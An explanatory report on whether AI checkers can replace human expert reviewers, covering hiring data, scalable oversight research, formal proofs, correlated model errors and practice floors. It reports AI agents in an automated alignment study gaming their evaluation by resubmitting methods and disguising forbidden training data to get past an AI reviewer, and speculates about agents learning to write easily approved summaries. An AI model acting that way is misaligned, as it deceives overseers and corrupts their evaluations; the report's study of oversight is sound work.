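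Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Jobs that AI can help with are often jobs that people can do from home, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports Lambert and Schindler's finding that the apparent effect of AI becomes considerably weaker in some settings once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure to the payroll data, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. Remote work could plausibly discourage junior hiring, since Ide cites evidence that young engineers learn more when they sit near experienced colleagues.

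Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree makes the biggest difference, halving the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out two possible explanations, and the data cannot show which is right. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may do its damage in the jobs that require degrees, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

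Findings from other studies conflict. A review by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions studies that found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022 onwards. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites a Swedish study with a similar result, but also work by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD that found no distinct decline in junior hiring, or no higher unemployment, after language models arrived. Another study it describes found that job postings fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the gap they found is larger than the one in national surveys, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

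Fewer young people are probably entering exposed occupations at the firms in the ADP sample, which are larger than average, and AI is probably part of the reason. No general collapse in junior hiring is visible. The figures also don't directly measure how many people are becoming experts. The exposed occupations include customer service, where few people are training to become reviewers, and a count of 22-to-25-year-olds misses most hospital residents, who are older. Headcounts also don't show who teaches novices. In Ide's model, automation that moves novices away from the best experts can slow the spread of knowledge even if entry-level employment doesn't fall, while technology that lets more novices learn from those experts speeds it up.

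The dispute over why firms are hiring fewer graduates matters more for predicting how long the decline will last than for estimating the expertise already lost. A graduate who wasn't hired because of interest rates or remote work will be missing from the profession in ten years, just like one who was replaced with AI. But if the causes are temporary, hiring should recover on its own, and a few years of low hiring would do limited harm. If AI is the cause, low hiring may continue for as long as AI keeps improving, unless the value of graduates rises quickly enough to win Rayo's race.

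### Pay as a late signal

People who expect a shortage answer the argument from pay by saying that pay responds to the supply of experts available today. The juniors whom firms did not hire in 2024 would not have become senior reviewers by 2026, so their absence does not yet make reviewers scarce. In the ADP data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10 percent after November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that firms had so far adjusted employment but hardly changed base pay at all, though their measure excludes bonuses and shares. A student looking at salaries now would see little sign that the profession will need more people later.

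Salaries should rise when the small cohorts from the years of reduced hiring are old enough to be seniors. But the people drawn in by the higher pay will still need the full training period, and there will be fewer seniors to teach them. The size of the resulting gap depends on how deeply hiring was cut and for how long.

Defenders of adjustment can answer that firms don't have to wait for salaries to rise. Firms know roughly when their partners will retire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main figures every month, so a falling intake is visible years before it affects the supply of seniors. This gives firms early information but much less incentive to act on it, because a firm that trains more people in 2026 pays for the training while its rivals can still hire them afterwards. Waiting for salaries to rise, however, delays the response by years. If English solicitors' pay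 jumps in 2032 because too few people started in 2026, a school leaver who responds by beginning a six-year apprenticeship will qualify in 2038.

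## The case that AI systems can take over the checking

By 2038, when that school leaver qualifies, AI may be able to check contracts well enough that firms need far fewer solicitors to do it. People who expect this would have humans only set the standard for the work and audit a sample of it. They expect *m*, the machine's share of the checking in Gan's formula, to come close to one. If *m* were nine-tenths instead of a fifth, doubling the outputs would cut the checked share only from 0.95 to 0.925, instead of from 0.6 to 0.4.

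An audit also needs few people. If an expert checks 300 items picked at random and finds no errors, the firm can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all its items are wrong, whether it produced ten thousand or ten million. This assumes that the expert recognises every error. If the expert notices only half of them, the firm can be equally confident only that fewer than 2 percent are wrong. Rare errors are harder to rule out, because an expert would have to check about 30,000 items without finding an error to show that fewer than one in ten thousand is wrong. The AI checks themselves therefore have to be very good where a single error can kill someone.

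### Critics, debaters and weak supervisors

The simplest method is critique, in which one model does the work, a second lists what is wrong with it, and a person decides whether each complaint is right. The hope is that confirming an error takes less skill than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) tested this on summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) trained a critic on code in which people had planted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, graders preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone. A person can dismiss a false complaint fairly easily, but critique doesn't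 help with errors the critic misses.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models debate before a judge, with the second trained to look for whatever the first left out. Suppose one model claims that a two-hundred-page contract protects the buyer. The other answers that clause 14 lets the seller withdraw, and the first replies that clause 31 overrides clause 14. The judge has to read two clauses instead of two hundred pages. Training rewards whichever model persuades the judge, so the method works only if false claims are harder to defend than to attack.

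In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could not see a story answered questions about it correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate between models that could see it, compared with 60 percent without help. But these judges had the skill to understand the story and lacked only the text. Engels and colleagues came closer to the harder problem of checkers who lack the skill in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), where weaker models oversaw stronger ones in four games. They estimated how often the weaker model would succeed against one 400 Elo points ahead, a lead with which a chess player can expect to win about ten games in eleven. The weaker model would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debate but only 10 percent of the time in a game about finding backdoors in code.

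A third method has a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising AI that surpasses them. The weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model trains on the labels. The result is measurable as the share of the gap that training closes:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

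If the weak model scores 60 percent, and the strong model scores 80 percent when trained on correct labels and 72 percent when trained on the weak model's labels, training on the weak labels has closed 0.6 of the gap. In the original experiments, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, which reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Much less of the gap closed when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, which is closer to a reviewer's job. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the gains depend heavily on differences in what the two models have learned. If the strong model lacks the same knowledge as the weak one, it has little basis for correcting the weak model's labels.

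### Formal proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has a much stricter kind of automatic check. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. People have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a proof-checking system. For decades few mathematicians used such systems, because translating an ordinary proof into formal code took experts a very long time.

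AI has made the translation fast. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that a Meta paper of May 2026 claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks but contained many errors. By early September, Anthropic's agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using some 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it worked. In November a start-up, Axiom Math, announced that it had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. It reported that, in the process, AI had found 96 minor errors that years of human checking had missed in 47 published papers.

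The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results, or about 156. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. By either count, more than half of the results had no formal check.

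A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because one sign error had invalidated an argument in the first and a construction on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised fourteen more. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. However, a human author rarely gives referees papers covering 372 problems in one afternoon.

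If Lean accepts a proof with no missing steps or extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone must still check that the statement expresses the intended claim. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than two is true, because no such primes exist. A faulty definition can make a theorem true for the same empty reason without looking absurd. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

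Checking the formal statement can be a much smaller job than checking the proof. One 199-page paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery. Somebody outside OpenAI has also rerun the proof check. A mathematician who reads those nine lines carefully, and trusts the kernel and the library, has good reason to believe the result without reading the paper. If law or medicine had anything similar, the shortage of reviewers would be far less worrying.

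A Lean proof can compile even when the written proof it was translated from is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked to put this argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the right factors, and the code compiled.

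Bastounis and colleagues found such mismatches in OpenAI's solution, announced in September, to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds the derivatives of a function by using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They claim that the Lean code does not verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does describe a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts and doesn't show how often translations of actual papers go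 wrong.

GPT-6 Astra helped to find the mismatch in that lemma. The researchers told it which lemma worried them, and in under four minutes it located the extra derivative in the paper and in the code. Supporters of AI checking have roughly this division of labour in mind, though it required people who knew which lemma to suspect.

Mathematicians have confirmed the October results slowly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in formal proof, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and some to contain possibly serious errors, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. His view is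 an informed guess, because many of the papers have not been read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also had OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol review one of the high-profile results, and the review called it "a serious hallucination". A reader who could not judge the result could not have told whether the result or the review was wrong.

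A formal proof also doesn't show who had the idea first. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Human experts needed days of reading to establish this. When OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, it published a Lean proof but still arranged for three computer scientists to verify and explain it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Two of them had helped to propose the hypothesis in 1999. Lean removes the most laborious part of the check, but the rest still requires specialists, who may take longer to explain the result than to verify it.

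### Anthropic's automated researchers

Most expert work can't be checked mechanically, the way a kernel checks a formal proof. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI could do research in one such field, alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or on its fellowship programme.

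Five AI agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the existing research, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. For each benchmark, or standard test, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closed. It then took the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark got zero overall. It also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

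For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. The result supports the claim that AI can generate and test many ideas cheaply more strongly than the claim that its judgement is better than an experienced researcher's.

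They also tried a version of weak supervision. Claude Sonnet 5, the slightly weaker model on a general index of ability, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Opus scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Because Sonnet was only slightly weaker, the result doesn't show what would happen with a much weaker supervisor.

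People chose the benchmarks and set the rules, and AI did most of the judging. Fixed rules scored some tests, while language models graded others. One copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code and approved it before training. Another investigated suspected cheating afterwards and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others had disguised forbidden training data to get past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. However, the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that Claude recognised. The agent, the reviewer and the investigator were all Claude, so they would probably all miss any kind of cheating that the model fails to recognise.

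The held-out tests give some protection. One benchmark for each failure was hidden from the agents, and the best methods improved the model on all ten. They also improved larger models. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that people already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) consider the rest of alignment research, where there is often no agreed test of success. They argue that even AI agents that are not trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave developers confident in an unsafe system.

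### When models make the same mistakes

How much a second checker helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an AI gets 10 percent of items wrong, and an AI checker misses a tenth of the errors. One checker leaves 1 percent of items wrong, and a second, independent one leaves 0.1 percent. Now suppose that every model misses the same three-tenths of the errors, and each checker still misses a tenth of the rest. One checker then leaves 3.7 percent of items wrong, two leave about 3.1 percent, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 3 percent.

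AI models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and, more worryingly, between more accurate models. An AI checker that reaches the same wrong answer as the model it checks will approve the work.

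Goel and colleagues corrected their measure of similarity for accuracy, since two good models often agree because both are right. They too found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared errors could still fall. But the remaining errors would be the ones a second model is least likely to catch, and people may have stopped looking for them by then.

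The obvious reply is to use a checker from another company, or one that works differently, and the evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests this should help somewhat. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested checkers that differ more, comparing general language models with specialised models built to mark work against written criteria more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main specialised model, even at high effort. A second specialised model, from another vendor and with a different underlying model, showed correlated errors on six of the seven sets of graded scores. Sending cases from the cheaper specialised model to the more expensive language model brought only small gains.

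Those results need some caution, because an "error" there means a disagreement with human raters, and the raters also disagreed with one another. The study lists unstated conventions among the raters, shared training and overly literal reading as possible causes, but cannot separate them. If unstated conventions are the main cause, better criteria might fix much of the problem, but senior experts would have to write them because they are the ones who know the conventions.

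A better reply is to test the checker against something that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. Lean does this for proofs, and Chen and colleagues did part of it with held-out benchmarks. A hospital could compare an AI's reading of old scans with what surgery later found. In fields where the outcome never becomes clear, people can plant errors and count how many the checker catches, which also measures verification capacity in the sense Gan and Gan want. Such a test needs only a few experts, but they have to be good and stay in practice while AI does the daily work. A law firm that removed the liability cap from one contract in every hundred would soon learn whether its AI reviewer notices missing caps, but it would learn very little about errors nobody there had thought to plant.

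## The case for limiting automation to what people can still check

The experts who test an AI checker, or take over when it fails, have to keep their skills up while AI does the daily work. People who want to limit automation think this won't happen by itself. They want organisations to deliberately maintain and measure their capacity to have people check AI work, and to delay automation wherever that capacity is missing.

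Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have developed the most precise version of this concern. Their model explains why even a careful organisation might let its reviewers' skills decline, though they don't call for a general slowdown.

### Why better checkers leave less human skill

In the model, an organisation wants to catch a particular kind of error. Its reviewers and its automated checker each supply evidence. The measure of that evidence is d′ ("d-prime"), a standard score for how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work. If the sources of evidence are independent, the squares add up:

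d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline is how well people can detect errors without training in the task, which the illustration sets at 0.25. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, they catch a share of errors equal to Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x.

Suppose the reviewers have a skill of 2.46. With no checker, they catch 50 percent of errors, and one more unit of skill would raise this to 61 percent. The same unit would raise detection from 91.1 to 93.5 percent with a checker worth 6.25, and from 99.6 to 99.7 percent with one worth 16. The extra training costs the same in each case, so there is less reason to pay for it when the checker is better.

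Each period, the organisation decides how much routine work to keep for practice and how much training to buy, while 15 percent of its existing skill disappears. It knows about this loss and bears the full harm of every error it misses. The table gives the results when a checker fails after working for a long time. Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration, so all the figures are model outputs, not measurements of real reviewers.

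| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Replacing the weakest checker with the best raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0 to 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. People with no training in the task would catch about 13 percent, so reviewers at the organisation with the best checker are only slightly better than beginners.

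The organisation with the better checker still misses fewer errors on average. In the illustration, checkers are out of action a fifth of the time, and over the long run the organisation with the best one misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. The case for keeping more skill therefore has to rest on when errors get through, not on their total number. During interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 percent, and the one with the weakest misses 23.0 percent.

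An organisation could instead set a floor, for example by requiring that its reviewers always be able to catch half of the errors unaided. In the illustration, this raises costs by about 15 percent with the best checker and not at all with the two weaker ones. Few firms would voluntarily accept this increase if other people suffer most of the harm. When Gan and Gan assume that an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30 percent of the harm, the share of errors it detects at the start of an interruption drops from 50 to 23 percent.

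The quick recovery in the table is probably too optimistic for most professions, because the model assumes that new training takes effect in the next period and works equally well however few skilled people are left to teach. The main result may be too pessimistic for some tools, because it depends on the checker replacing human skill. A tool that finds evidence only an expert can interpret would make that skill more valuable. The model also covers only failures that somebody notices. If a checker missed a new kind of error and nobody noticed, people would keep relying on it without knowing that they should take over.

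### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation that discovers a shortage can promise to train more people, but the promise doesn't help with decisions it has to make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan work out how much skill it must already have. Suppose it needs a capability of 1 whenever the checker is down, loses 10 percent of its capability each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to count. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729, and it falls short each time. To have 1 left at the end, it must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372. In general,

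starting stock = capability needed / (share kept each period)ˡᵃᵍ⁻¹

The loss rate is invented, but the lag in real professions can be very long. An English solicitor apprenticeship takes six years, so if each period is one year, the same loss rate requires a starting stock of 1.69.

Trainees already in training reduce the reserve an organisation needs. If newly qualified trainees add 0.1 each period, they replace what the organisation loses, and a starting stock of 1 is enough. A law firm that stops hiring trainees therefore needs a bigger surplus of skill among its seniors just as it stops adding to that surplus.

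During an interruption, reviewers with less skill can compensate by flagging more work as doubtful. If they wrongly flag 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, the organisation with the best checker catches 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent. An organisation can also postpone decisions or suspend the service, and may then need no human reserve at all. How far it should automate therefore depends partly on whether its work can wait. A company can usually wait a week to sign a contract, but a hospital can't wait a week to read an emergency scan, so the hospital has more reason to keep people who can work unaided.

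### Testing people with the checker switched off

To find out how much skill it has, an organisation would give its reviewers cases they haven't seen, some faulty and some sound, for which other people have independently established the right answers. Where natural errors are rare, it can plant some. The reviewers would work through comparable cases with the checker and without it. The organisation has to count false alarms as well as missed errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The score is

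d′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of the bell curve. A team that catches 50 of 100 errors and wrongly flags 5 of 100 sound cases scores 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. The square is 2.71, and subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves 2.46 of human skill. To catch 90 percent of errors at the same rate of false alarms, the team would need 8.31, more than three times as much.

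The same test can show whether people use the checker well. If the team's squared score rises from 2.71 to 8.96 with the checker on, the checker has added 6.25. If the checker's own squared score is 9, some of its evidence is being wasted, either because the reviewers deferred to it when they knew better or because both notice the same things. Periodically scoring the checker alone on fresh cases would also reveal any unnoticed decline in its performance.

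Small tests are imprecise, though. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the squared score of 2.71 has a standard error of about 0.8. A small law firm could use such a test to learn that its reviewers are far below a 90 percent target, but it would struggle to detect one period's loss of skill, which is 0.37 in this example.

Gan and Gan also propose a trial, which they have not run. Teams would receive a checking tool in random order, and researchers would regularly test them without it. Some randomly chosen teams would also get extra training. The trial would separate lost skill from changes in the cases or in effort, which a before-and-after comparison like the colonoscopy study can't do.

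### Practice floors for reactors, aircraft and offices

Some regulators already set practice floors, rules that make people regularly do a minimum amount of the work themselves. US federal regulations require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter (eCFR). For a shift to count, the operator must hold a position on the shift crew that requires a licence, carry out its duties and be responsible for them, rather than just be in the control room (definition reproduced by FindLaw).

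According to Gan and Gan, an operator who works fewer than the required shifts must complete 40 hours of these duties under supervision before resuming. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. The practice matters because an operator could work all the required shifts without anything going wrong at the plant.

An American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did. But other simulator research found that pilots who rely on automation retain their aircraft-handling skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. A pilot might therefore meet the 90-day requirement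 while those cognitive skills are out of practice.

Encouraging practice without measuring it has already caused trouble in aviation. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was in a poor position to determine how often pilots did so. Gan and Gan cite no study of whether the reactor or airline rule keeps people capable, so these rules are better evidence that minimum practice requirements are workable than that they are effective.

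Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules for other kinds of checking: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. The invented examples below show what such rules could look like.

| Profession | Unaided work | Test | Return after falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Review a set number of contracts each quarter before seeing the AI's comments | Contracts with planted defects, such as an altered definition, mixed with sound ones | A colleague rereads the next twenty contracts |
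| Radiologists | Read a share of scans before seeing the AI's result | Old scans for which surgery or later follow-up established the answer | A second radiologist reads the same scans for a month |
| Code reviewers | Review some changes and trace some faults without AI | Code containing bugs that caused past outages, mixed with sound code | A second reviewer must approve each change |

The minimum share of work that experts do unaided should depend on test results. If radiologists who read one scan in fifty unaided score as well as those who read one in ten, the extra unaided reading wastes their time. Patients would still benefit from AI, because the radiologist could record an opinion before looking at the AI's result. The rule would be hardest to apply to lawyers, who often disagree about whether a clause is defective, so a panel would have to agree on the correct answers before anyone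 took the test.

A practice floor, which requires firms to keep some work unaided, can preserve skill only in people who already have it. It does not make firms hire juniors, although juniors could do the required unaided work beside a senior. A profession that adopted a practice floor but cut its intake would have well-practised reviewers only until its current staff retired.

### Supervising agents

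Supervising an AI agent is harder than reviewing a finished contract, because the supervisor has to follow what the agent is doing while it edits files, uses other software and changes its plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this takes knowledge of the work, critical judgement, and situation awareness, meaning an understanding of what the system is currently doing. They think that supervising itself weakens these abilities.

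Agents often ask users to approve their next step. After many harmless requests, people stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced developers who trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

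Tired supervisors could also make later agents harder to supervise. If a developer counts approvals as a sign of success when training an agent, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, because people approve them. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and do not claim to have observed it.

They want limits on what an agent may do without permission, and explicit checks before steps with serious consequences. Supervisors would regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. Employers would plant errors in the agent's output, and a supervisor who missed them might get a break or retraining. The person approving the work should not benefit from its approval. They acknowledge that some of these ideas have obvious drawbacks. Software that records how long each person spends on a review could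 help detect fatigue, but a manager could also use it to judge performance, and reviewers would soon learn to leave the window open longer.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but their evidence that people are failing to adapt is weak. It consists largely of developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which shows that supervisors lose ability over the years. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting, and that an interface won't help much if the supervisor has been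 approving requests all day.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work on its own. Real-time oversight may be impractical when agents work at superhuman speed. In that case, someone who wants to limit automation to what people can check would slow the agent down or give it less to do.

### What the 2026 calls for pacing ask for

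In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It says society may need time to "strengthen oversight", but does not mention the supply of people who could do the overseeing.

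Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic countries would coordinate standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects the evaluators to check in detail whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to have.

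His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the speed limit could make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei said the limit is meant to make sure that humans "stay in the loop of AI development".

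Neither the three steps nor the five principles, as he lists them, include training more people who can check AI work or keeping existing experts in practice. Yet several of them would increase the demand for such people, because somebody has to audit the risk assessments and work as an embedded evaluator. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that access is already a problem, because the companies have let evaluators in without giving them everything they promised. But even full access would be of little use to an evaluator who could not recognise a flawed experiment.

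The delays are also short compared with the time it takes to train an expert. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate and argues that companies need to stop. Two weeks, or even 90 days, could give existing experts time to test a model, but nobody becomes an expert in that time. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain overall would help more. The human researchers in Chen and colleagues' alignment experiment had worked in AI safety for an average of only 2.5 years, so companies might be able to train some useful reviewers during a two-year delay if they hired them at the start.

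### Who checks the checker

People who would limit automation and people who would rely on AI checkers disagree largely about whether those checkers fail independently of the systems they check. The evidence that models share mistakes is evidence against independence, though it doesn't show how often shared mistakes would get past a checker designed to avoid them. Gan and Gan's formula also assumes independence when it adds up the evidence from people and machines.

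Someone also has to establish that a checker works. Where neither a formal proof nor a later outcome can settle this, experts have to supply the right answers and keep supplying them as the work changes. Both sides therefore need some independent experts. A few hundred well-paid specialists might be enough to test the AI tools a whole profession uses, but they would be far too few to take over its daily work if those tools failed. It's also unclear whether even those few hundred could become good enough without years of ordinary practice.

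Delaying automation can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If an AI system finds tumours that doctors miss, keeping it out of hospitals until there are enough radiologists to check it will harm patients. Having radiologists read some scans first would do much less harm. Slowing automation makes more sense where many errors at once would be much worse than the same number spread over several years, as in running a power grid.

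Supporters of slower automation should change their minds about a field if teams in the trial that Gan and Gan propose kept their unaided skill while doing much less of the work, or if modest training preserved it. They should also accept AI checking where, over several years, AI checkers have caught nearly all the serious errors that later came to light, and different checkers have rarely missed the same ones. Supporters of AI checking should accept a practice floor if unaided detection fell in that trial and serious errors that practised reviewers could catch got through during real interruptions. They should be even more worried if experts doing blind audits kept finding serious errors that several AI checkers had all approved, because those errors would be getting through even when every checker appeared to be working.

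## How a cut in junior intake becomes a shortage of seniors

Practice floors and blind audits can keep today's reviewers capable, but those reviewers will retire. The number of replacements depends on intake, the number of juniors who enter the profession each year. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much a cut in intake reduces the supply of seniors, and when.

### A profession of 100,000 seniors

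A hypothetical profession has 100,000 seniors, who each serve for 25 years. Every year 4,000 of them leave, and 4,000 juniors who have finished eight years of training take their place. Nobody drops out of training, so the profession also takes on 4,000 new juniors a year. At the start of year 0, firms cut this intake by 40 percent, to 2,400 a year.

The number of seniors doesn't change until year 8, because everyone who becomes a senior before then started training before the cut. In year 8 the first small cohort finishes training, so 2,400 new seniors replace the 4,000 who leave, and the total falls by 1,600. If the cut lasts five years, the total falls by the same amount each year until it reaches 92,000 at the end of year 12. The total then stays at 92,000 for twenty years, because a normal intake only replaces the people who leave. The gap starts to close in year 33, when the first small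 cohort retires.

Firms might instead keep intake low until they see a shortage. If they restore it as soon as the first small cohort finishes in year 8, eight small cohorts will already have entered, and the stock falls to 87,200. If they never restore it, the stock reaches 60,000 at the end of year 32 and stays there.

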